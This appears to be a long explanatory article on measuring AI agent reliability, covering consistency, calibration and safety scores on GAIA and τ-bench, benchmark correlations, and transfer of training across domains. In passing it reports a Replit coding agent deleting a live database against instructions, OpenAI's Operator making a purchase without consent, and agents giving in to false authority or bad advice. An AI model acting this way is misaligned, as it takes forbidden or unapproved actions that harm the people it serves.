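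Real agents come close to the bottom row. The most accurate agent on GAIA succeeded on 79.2% of runs and scored 0.79 for calibration, 0.57 for discrimination and 0.80 on the Brier score, only slightly better than it would have done by claiming certainty on every run.

The bottom row also shows a weakness in the study's design. Rabanser and colleagues built their metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically count as gains in reliability. But an agent that always claims certainty has a Brier score equal to its success rate, so its predictability rises whenever its accuracy improves, even if its stated confidence never changes.

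### How bad the failures are

GPT-4o also served as an LLM judge, a language model that scores an agent's work. It checked the record of each run against a list of rules. For τ-bench, the rules included verifying the customer's identity, charging and refunding the right amount, changing bookings only with consent, and not giving in to pleading or false claims of authority.

Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For tasks with one, the worst violation gets a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), and the harm score is 1 minus the average weight. The combined safety score is

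$$1-(\text{share of tasks with a violation})\times(\text{average severity of those violations})$$

Suppose one refund agent breaks a minor rule on 40 of 1,000 requests, and another commits a serious violation, such as refunding a stranger, on 10. If safety is scored as 1 minus the violation rate times severity, with severity set at 0.25 for the minor violations and 1 for the serious ones, both agents score 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25 and 1 − 0.01 × 1), although no shop owner would call them equally safe. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. They recommend treating safety as a condition an agent has to meet.

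The judge scored errors from 0 to 10. In its instructions, scores of 6 to 8 were "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example, and scores above 8 were "critical". When the researchers calculated the harm score, they counted the 6 to 8 band as medium and gave full weight only to scores above 8, so a harm score can look reassuring even when customers' data has leaked.

On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the fewest rules and rarely committed serious violations. On GAIA, every agent's compliance was between 0.98 and 1.00. All 15 harm scores there are exactly 0.50 or 1.00, which suggests each rests on very few violations or none.

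Rabanser and colleagues also examined some well-known incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A few months earlier, a journalist had asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought some for $31.43 without asking him. The researchers argue that harm and compliance tests would have exposed these weaknesses before release. That is plausible, but they matched metrics to incidents after the fact and did not run the tests on those systems.

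### Where the two benchmarks disagree

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over two years of new models. Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability is easier to achieve on τ-bench because its tools are well defined and its database always responds the same way, while agents on GAIA work on the open web.

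The pattern is less clear for single metrics. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents by combined consistency. Its top five had outcome consistency between 0.58 and 0.77 and resource consistency between 0.80 and 0.85. The top agents on GAIA had more consistent outcomes (0.73 to 0.84) but less consistent resource use (0.71 to 0.77). So an agent on τ-bench was likely to use about the same resources each time but could still get a different result.

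Paraphrasing lowered success rates more on GAIA than on τ-bench, though not for every agent. Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows the eight most robust agents keeping 84% to 98% of their normal success rate. The top eight on GAIA kept a similar 82% to 100%. The difference was among the less robust agents, with six of the 15 on GAIA keeping less than 80%. One of those six had the highest overall reliability score on GAIA, yet its success rate of 68.5% would fall to about 53% with hurriedly typed questions. The researchers' explanation is that a misread request in τ-bench still leads to one of a few possible tool calls, whereas on GAIA it can lead the agent to run the wrong search.

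The benchmarks differ most on confidence. Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, was generally better on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, 12 of the 15 agents scored 0.71 or more. On τ-bench, most agents did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With newer models, discrimination improved on τ-bench but mostly fell from a good starting point on GAIA, where two of the three most accurate agents had some of the lowest discrimination scores, at 0.57 and 0.63.

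Rabanser and colleagues suspect that the customer's replies in τ-bench give an agent clues about whether it has succeeded. This might explain the improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with scores so close to chance. A few tasks can also change the τ-bench discrimination scores a lot. An agent with 80.8% accuracy, for example, failed only 25 of its 130 runs, and some of those were repeated failures on the same task.

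Calibration is the clearest example of a failure pattern that did not carry over. Every agent was overconfident on τ-bench, including Claude Opus 4.7, though newer Claude models were less so. On GAIA, Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. A manager who discounted Opus 4.7's confidence because of its τ-bench results would make the error worse on GAIA.

Some patterns appeared on both GAIA and τ-bench. From run to run, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them, and most handled tool faults well. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a task. Models that reason at length before answering were more reliable on average, but they were not more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench.

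Two benchmarks are enough to refute a general claim, such as that newer agents are better at recognising their own failures. But they provide only one pair of domains, so they can't show how often a reliability profile carries over. They also can't show why a result changes, because GAIA and τ-bench differ in scaffold, number of tasks, openness of the environment and the presence of a customer all at once. GAIA's three difficulty levels allow a cleaner comparison within one benchmark. Harder GAIA questions made resource use less consistent for most models but had no systematic effect on robustness.

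### What flawed tasks do to reliability scores

The researchers also scored agents on all 50 τ-bench airline tasks to see how much the 24 faulty ones mattered. According to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned airline set, some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, some required cancelling a flight against the policy, and some tasks involved dates already in the past.

With the faulty tasks gone, predictability and safety improved for almost every agent, and calibration improved most. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on each of 50 tasks and gets 45 right, so its confidence matches its success rate. If faulty answer keys reject ten of those correct answers, its measured success rate falls to 70% and it appears overconfident by 20 points.

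Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, possibly because of how they are calculated. An answer key that rejects a correct answer every time turns five successes into five failures, and either result scores 1 for consistency. A tester therefore can't use good consistency scores as evidence that the answer keys are right. Robustness is a ratio between the success rates under normal and changed conditions, so it stays the same if faulty keys lower both rates by the same proportion.

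### Objections to the study

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that reliability will stop being a problem as models improve. They point out that agents are still far from perfect accuracy and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models catch up. They admit that progress is slow only in relative terms, since a linear extrapolation of their own results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't believe this projection because they expect, but have not shown, that going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

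Consistency is also not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is a poor one, and an agent that can solve a problem in several ways may cope better with obstacles. The researchers say users can reweight or leave out any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews of new papers, objects that they give no guidance on how to choose the weights. Equal weights can hide differences between agents. On GAIA, for example, an agent with 25.7% accuracy and one with 76.2% both have an overall reliability of 0.82. The reviewer also asks whether the metrics are correlated, in which case the overall score would count the same strength twice.

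The researchers used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so they plan to test others, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their repairs to the GAIA scaffold show how much a scaffold can affect results. In the earlier version, agents failed every task with an Excel attachment because a software component was missing. These failures would have counted as perfectly consistent failure by the agent. Agents could also reach the answers in a file stored beside the task or on websites that host copies of GAIA, and the researchers have blocked access to both.

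Rabanser and colleagues also accept that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that switching off random word choice may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The PREreview reviewer adds that self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the question, and that nobody has established how reliable the LLM judge is. The team acknowledges the problem with the judge and intends to check safety scores against human assessments.

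The dashboard has no results for models newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, and according to a note there, the team has not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. It is therefore unknown whether the pattern on GAIA still holds for the latest agents.

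## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

GAIA and τ-bench are only one pair of benchmarks. Average scores can be compared across many more pairs, because developers and independent testers publish results on dozens of tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared the benchmarks in its database two at a time and found that models that do well on one usually do well on the other.

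This result concerns the ranking of models. A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that says how far two tests put the same models in the same order. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two tests rank $n$ models without ties, and $d$ is the difference between a model's two positions, the usual (Spearman) version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

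Suppose two tests rank five models in the same order, except that the top two models trade places with each other and so do the bottom two. Four models have each moved one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The median correlation over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two models picked at random will rank in the same order on two benchmarks about 80% of the time when the benchmarks share a category, and only slightly less often, about 75% of the time, when they don't.

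These figures are less reliable than they look. The write-up gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and its notes on method swap the 0.79 and the 0.68. Some pairs of benchmarks may have only five models in common, and two unrelated tests of five models would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more by chance one time in 15. The most important caveat comes from Epoch AI, which warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

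### The general capability factor

Principal component analysis shows how few numbers per model are needed to reproduce a table of scores. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, and each later component accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. When the first component accounts for a large share of the variation and all its weights are positive, researchers call it a general capability factor.

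A large first component mostly restates the fact that scores correlate. If every pair among $K$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

$$r + \frac{1-r}{K}$$

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The snapshot had 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The formula gives a share of 81% for that correlation, and the measured share was 79.4%.

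Other studies found that a single factor explained a similar or larger share of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a share of 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller first component, which explained about half the variance. One reason may be that the analysis included tests of video, games and computer use. Many scores were also missing, and the software estimated them from the five most similar models.

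The second component was much weaker, and only borderline when compared with components from random data. It gives positive weights to tests of agent tasks, such as office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the lowest was GPT-5, which is why the essay's title refers to "Claudiness". The essay dates from the release of Google's Gemini 3, so its rankings are old. They still matter to a shop choosing an agent, because they show that two models with similar general scores can differ on the kind of work the shop needs.

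### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI relies on the general factor for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. Each benchmark in the index has an S-shaped curve that converts this number into an expected score. The curve rises at higher numbers for harder benchmarks, and more steeply for benchmarks that separate models more sharply. Epoch AI estimates the curves and the models' numbers together, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were tested on mostly different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

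The median rank correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, and the correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96. High correlations are expected because the index is calculated from those benchmarks. A highly specialised model may get a low general index despite being very good in its own field. Partly for this reason, there are also separate indices for domains such as mathematics and software engineering. If a model has a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160, its mathematics scores are what one would expect from a model with a general index of 160.

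A September 2026 extension of the index gives each model four numbers instead of one, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It also includes groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. People tend to find the puzzles easy and the science questions hard, while many models show the opposite pattern, so a single number could not rank people and models correctly on both.

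The table of test-takers and benchmarks behind this model is only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. Many arrangements of abilities fit such sparse data equally well, and repeated runs at first produced different axes. The runs agreed only after the builders assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

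The four-axis version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single number does, which is good evidence that benchmarks measure more than one thing, although some of the improvement may come from including people. The axes depend on the added assumptions, so a model's position on the agentic axis is a weak reason to buy it.

### How a wide range of models raises the correlation

Suppose a model's score on any benchmark is the sum of a shared ability and a skill specific to that domain. The domain skills are independent of each other, and each has a standard deviation of 1 across models. If the shared ability has standard deviation $\sigma$, two benchmarks have $\sigma^2$ of variance in common out of $\sigma^2+1$ in each, so their correlation is

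$$r=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}$$

Nothing about the benchmarks changes from row to row in the table below. Only the spread of ability among the tested models does.

| Spread of shared ability (σ) | Correlation | Chance that two models keep their order | First component with 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 86% | 91% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 80% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 56% | 27% |

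Published correlations between benchmarks usually come from models that vary widely in ability. Epoch AI cites METR's measurements of the length of tasks agents can complete, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL. A benchmark that covers only models released since December 2024 could more easily rank them differently from other benchmarks.

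The bottom row usually describes a buyer's situation. The refund shop is choosing among three or four current models with much the same general ability, not between a 2019 model and a 2025 one. In the simple model above, a correlation of 0.73 implies a spread of about 1.6. On a shortlist with a third of that spread, the correlation would be about 0.23. If one of those models beats another at coding, it is only slightly more likely than not to beat it at refunds too. Random error in the scores would weaken the relation further.

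Real data show an effect in the same direction, though its size is uncertain. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. When he removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so there might be no drop. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

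In Krakauer's data, removing the time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. The remaining correlations were all positive and averaged 0.71. Model size has a similar effect to release date. Zhu reports that removing the influence of size from the scores of openly available models lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026).

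A general factor therefore remains after these corrections. But correcting for release date doesn't remove the difference between a flagship and a small model released in the same month, and the small model would score lower on almost any test. Correlations among flagships alone could be much lower. When Krakauer split his models by period, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for four released after September 2024. Four models are too few to show growing specialisation, because their scores can vary in at most three independent directions, so even random numbers would produce a large first component.

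Zhu also tested how well scores on other benchmarks predict the score on one that is left out, using four tests meant to resemble paid work, including τ²-bench, the customer-service test. The average score on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release date and model size alone. Predictions from the average score were typically off by nearly half a standard deviation, measured across all 96 configurations. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but the models on a shortlist may differ by less than the typical error.

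### One ability or many separate improvements

The essay on Claudiness gives two possible reasons why a single component accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability improves results on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything.

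Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters in practice to the refund shop. If a developer spends a year making its model better at programming, the new version should also handle refunds better in the deep world. In the contingent world, it will do so only if the developer also worked on something like customer service.

There are past examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which would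 be less necessary if general ability were enough, though that training might still bring wide benefits.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence as the cause. Critics replied that tests would also correlate if each drew on many small skills and any two tests shared some of them. Krakauer applies this argument to language models. For agents, it suggests a middle position, in which skills carry over between two jobs to the extent that the jobs share steps.

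Researchers can compare these explanations by training a model further in only one domain and testing it in others. If there is one underlying ability, scores should rise in every domain. If abilities are separate, only the score in the trained domain should rise. If jobs in different domains share some steps, scores should rise more in domains that share more steps with the trained one.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

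Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used both methods on the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics problems. They tested it on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks (science, coding, planning and medicine) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The table shows average scores.

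| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The published average for other reasoning after reinforcement learning is 60.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The middle column is weaker support for one underlying ability than it looks, because over half of the gain in other reasoning comes from a single planning test, on which the model went from 10.7 to 65.4. Without that test, the average gain is 9.5 points instead of 20.8. A base model has had little practice in answering questions in a required form, so a jump that large may mean that it learned how to present an answer. The training method matters too, since two ways of teaching the same subject had opposite effects on the simpler tasks (right-hand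 column). Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published models tuned for reasoning, and most of those that were good at mathematics had not improved in other areas.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained six copies of a model, each on 3,000 examples from a different domain, and tested every copy on all six domains. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training came from another domain, but scores in logic, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables rose substantially only with training in the same domain. The pattern was similar for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

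The researchers suggest that the first three domains are so common in a model's original training text that almost any further training brings out what the model already knows. They cite an earlier finding that models improve at mathematics even when the rewards in training are spurious. Results from other groups fit this explanation. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four domains it trained on, while its scores on logic and puzzles improved mainly when it trained on those domains. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8%, but the model remained poor at the games, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from skill at them.

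A rise in mathematics scores is therefore poor evidence that a skill has transferred from one domain to another. An unfamiliar domain is a better test, and a shop's own refund rules come closer to being unfamiliar because no public text contains them.

Scores do not always rise together. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average puzzle scores from 9.07 to 24.08 but made the model worse at coding. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that training on mathematics lowered scores outside the trained domain at every stage the researchers checked, and that the gap grew as training went on. Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of problems also matters. Harder mathematics problems raised scores on a competition test by 5.9 points more than a mixed set did, but left the model 9.2 points lower on a simple coding test.

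Skill at using tools may carry over more easily than knowledge of a subject. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model trained to solve mathematics problems by running code. Its performance, number of steps and answer length then changed in similar ways in physics, biology, business and philosophy.

### Training agents in one environment

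Agents also have to act on what a system returns. Two studies from 2026 trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in others.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a crafting game (TextCraft), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and ran each test task eight times. These are the changes in score, in points, for the 7-billion-parameter model:

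| Trained in | Change there | Average change elsewhere | Best elsewhere | Worst elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | +12.2 | −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | +18.5 | −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | +11.0 | +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | +5.9 | −1.6 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | +5.6 | −18.3 |

Training raised the larger model's score by an average of 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. The smaller model's average gains were 51 and 3.3 points. How well the gains carry over depends much more on the environment than on the difficulty of the tasks. When the larger model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

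The best and worst results support the idea that skills carry over when jobs share steps. Practice with the search engine added 18.5 points to the score in WebShop, an online shop that also depends on writing good queries and picking relevant details out of long pages. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list and struggled without it. A refund agent that had only worked with a payment system that lists the valid actions could have the same trouble with one that doesn't.

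The researchers also had GPT-5-mini sort the failed runs by cause. In every setting, more than 10% of errors came from agents sticking to a first conclusion without checking it. How often agents failed by losing track of earlier information depended on where they had trained. In WebShop, this caused 4.3% of the errors of agents trained there and 21.9% of the errors of agents trained elsewhere. No person appears to have checked these labels, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain.

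The second study found that scores fell outside the training environment, whereas the first found small gains. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. In the version covering all four environments, the agent first learned from examples of three of them, so that it had some success in all four before the main training. Training in one environment then raised the score there by an average of 36 points and lowered all 12 scores in other environments, by an average of about 4 points.

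The two groups used different models and methods, which may explain why one found slight gains elsewhere and the other slight losses. Both found that the effect elsewhere was small compared with the gain in the trained environment. If any practice improved a general ability, the gains elsewhere would have been larger.

Surface similarity between environments was a poor predictor of which training would do the least damage. The SciWorld score fell from 18.0 to 13.0 after training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle, and from 18.0 to 10.0 after training in ALFWorld, although ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like laboratory work. Liu and colleagues suggest that environments with more text to read and longer plans preserve other abilities better. They tested the effect of more text by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw. This reduced the average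 loss in all six combinations they tried. The effect of longer plans is more tentative because the study used only four environments.

All these experiments used models far smaller than current flagships, and larger models might generalise better. The models had also learned from vast amounts of text before the experiments began, so the results can't show how much of the general factor comes from that first stage. A larger model trained on more text may well improve at everything together during that stage. Both explanations could be right about different parts of a model's training.

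Separate training on many skills can explain why scores rise together only if one model can hold all those skills, and Xi and colleagues found that it can. Their agent scored 86.5 in WebShop after training there. After further training in TextCraft, it still scored 86.3 in WebShop, and it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly better than an agent trained only in TextCraft. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. A developer with enough training tasks could therefore raise scores across benchmarks, and the correlations would look the same as if a single ability had grown. A customer would notice the difference between separate skills and a single ability only on work unlike anything in the training, and, as Epoch AI points out, outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

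## What happens when the same agents are tested on other kinds of task

The training experiments altered a model and measured what else changed. A shop that buys a finished agent needs to know how that same agent, including its scaffold, performs on a different kind of work. For a long time there was little evidence on this, because benchmarks come with their own tools and interfaces, and researchers usually adapt the agent to each one. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, chose nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run the same scaffold with four or more of the models they wanted to compare.

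### One format for every benchmark

For *General Agent Evaluation* (2026), Bandel, Yehudai and colleagues wrote software that puts every benchmark into one format and connects it to any agent, whether the agent acts through tool calls, program code or a command line. They then ran every combination of five scaffolds, three models and six benchmarks, without tuning anything for a particular benchmark.

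According to Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard Data*, which describes the published results, the models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The scaffolds included Anthropic's Claude Code and one built with OpenAI's toolkit for agents. Three of the six benchmarks covered software repair, web research and tasks in everyday apps. The other three covered customer service, using the airline, retail and telecom parts of the τ-bench family.

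The choice of model accounted for 85 times as much variance in the results as the choice of scaffold. Because variance is measured in squared units, the typical difference between models was about nine times that between scaffolds. Changing the scaffold around a single model could still change a result by 11 percentage points.

Both findings can be true because a scaffold's effects can cancel out when averaged across benchmarks. Suppose one scaffold completes 85% of refunds and 65% of coding tasks, and another does the reverse. Both average 75%, so they look equivalent, but a company that only handles refunds would lose 20 percentage points by choosing the second.

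Bandel and colleagues conclude that general agents adapt to every domain tested, but by this they mean only that performance was "non-trivial". An agent that settled 40% of refunds would meet that standard and still be too unreliable for a shop to use. Their stronger result is that the general agents matched or beat the best published scores of agents built for the domain on more than half of the benchmarks.

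An expanded version of *General Agent Evaluation* adds two openly available models. Unlike the three commercial models, these consistently collapsed on particular scaffolds or benchmarks. Each type of scaffold also had characteristic errors. How an agent fails therefore depends partly on its scaffold, and a team that moves a model it knows into new software should expect some mistakes it hasn't seen before.

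### General and specialised scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the Princeton project behind the reliability dashboard, reports less favourable results for general scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The models date from 2025 or earlier, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 among the strongest.

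The researchers compared a general scaffold with a specialised one, using the same model in both. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. This is consistent with the results of Bandel and colleagues, who compared their agents with the best published scores, whatever model had produced them. A newer model can make up for a scaffold that isn't designed for the task.

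Specialising an agent can also lead to accidental cheating. Kapoor and colleagues had planned to use a specialised scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks too. After paying for the runs, they discovered that the worked examples in its prompt came from the benchmark, and discarded the results. A shop would make the same mistake if it wrote last month's hardest refund cases into its agent's instructions and then tested the agent on last month's cases.

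The best scaffold also depends on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. Comparing them using only one of these scaffolds would therefore favour one company. Costs varied even more than accuracy. Testing Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577 and testing GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points.

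Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, used the same scaffold, unchanged, in three very different environments. ARC-AGI-3 has visual games whose rules the player must discover, AGI Maze has labyrinths described in text, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 has practical command-line tasks. The table gives mean scores out of 100.

| Model and reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-3 (public games) | AGI Maze | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
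|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 50.9 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 63.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 60.4 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 69.4 | 86.9 |

The configurations rank in the same order on every test except the mazes, where the middle two trade places. But the gap between the best and worst configuration is 62 points on ARC-AGI-3, 18 in the mazes and 7 on Terminal-Bench. A buyer who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 scores would correctly pick the best configuration for command-line work, but might pay a lot for a small improvement. Absolute scores are not comparable across the tests, because the two game scores also reward using few actions.

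Rodionov then changed one instruction, telling the agent to stop and report whenever it was unsure instead of working until it had finished. A simple script answered each report with a reminder of the goal and no advice. The change raised the mean ARC-AGI-3 score in all four configurations, by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and the maze score in seven of eight comparisons. On Terminal-Bench, the effect ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points.

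The maze result is fairly good evidence of transfer, because Rodionov developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3 and did not use maze scores to choose it. However, the new instruction made agents use more computation in every game comparison, so the improvement may come from the extra computation.

A scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3 still scored higher on that benchmark, reaching 97.9 with the strongest configuration against 91.0 for the general scaffold with the new instruction. It contained no extra facts about the games, so its advantage came mainly from procedure. For example, the general agent relied on the task description to tell it when to restart a lost game. When Rodionov had a script handle restarts instead, the general scaffold closed 34% to 60% of the gap, depending on the configuration.

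The refund shop can similarly state its identity-check rule in the agent's instructions, or have the order system keep each record locked until the check is complete. The second approach takes work to set up for each workflow, but it doesn't depend on the agent following the rule.

### Five current models on six tests

Most of the shop's candidates will be recent models of similar ability. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare five such models in *XYEval*, although their main subject is how agents respond to bad advice. They ran each benchmark normally and then again with a plausible but wrong suggestion added to the task, such as a customer saying that an upgrade to business class will solve the problem. Each cell in the table gives the normal score, followed by the percentage change with the bad advice.

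| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 89.2, −11% | 89.1, −23% | 91.4, −27% | 85.6, −37% | 88.8, −26% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 90.0, −16% | 80.5, −21% | 79.8, −11% | 78.0, −9% | 77.2, −11% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repair) | 71.0, −16% | 57.5, −17% | 61.5, +2% | 53.8, −20% | 53.8, −31% |
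| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 67.9, −9% | 76.5, −24% | 67.4, −20% | 68.5, −34% | 67.4, −47% |
| MCP-Atlas (finding and combining tools) | 80.0, −6% | 77.8, −21% | 66.9, −18% | 83.0, −18% | 79.6, −26% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 45.5, −9% | 45.4, −16% | 51.8, −6% | 43.6, −12% | 46.8, −11% |

Four models each lead at least one test. Gemini 3.7 Flash is first in customer service and last on MCP-Atlas. The benchmark in the last row tests question answering without any actions, so it is weak evidence about agents. The rank correlation averages about 0.15 across the ten pairs of the other five benchmarks, not far from the 0.23 estimated in the previous section for a shortlist of similar models.

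Five models are too few to confirm that estimate, and some of their scores barely differ. On Terminal-Bench, four of the five are within 1.1 points of each other. With such a small sample, the correlations between pairs of benchmarks are erratic. The two software-repair tests correlate strongly (0.87), as expected, but τ²-bench correlates just as strongly with SWE-bench Pro. τ²-bench and MCP-Atlas both depend on using tools correctly, yet their correlation is −0.70. Wu and colleagues also ran two of the models on only a sample of the tasks in some benchmarks, which adds noise.

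The ranking of agents by resistance to bad advice also changed between domains. In customer service, Claude Opus 4.8 lost the smallest share of its score and Gemini 3.5 Flash the largest. In software repair, tested on SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash lost the smallest share, and Opus lost more than any of the Gemini models. This may be partly because the advice took different forms. For customer service, experts wrote fixed rules for choosing the wrong suggestion, and the simulated customer backed down if the agent objected. For software repair, a language model invented a wrong diagnosis after reading the correct fix. Still, an agent that resists bad suggestions from programmers may not resist them from customers.

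### Airline, retail and telecom customers

Moving an agent between the three parts of τ²-bench is closer to a change a business might make. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), retail tasks include returns, exchanges and refunds, airline tasks involve changes to bookings, seats and fares, and telecom tasks cover plan changes and troubleshooting. The telecom part is also "dual-control", meaning that the customer has to do some steps, such as changing a phone setting, and the agent has to talk the customer through them.

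*Rufus-Air* (2026) reports results for four openly available models on all three parts, including the one named in its title. Each score is the average of four runs per task, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating the customer.

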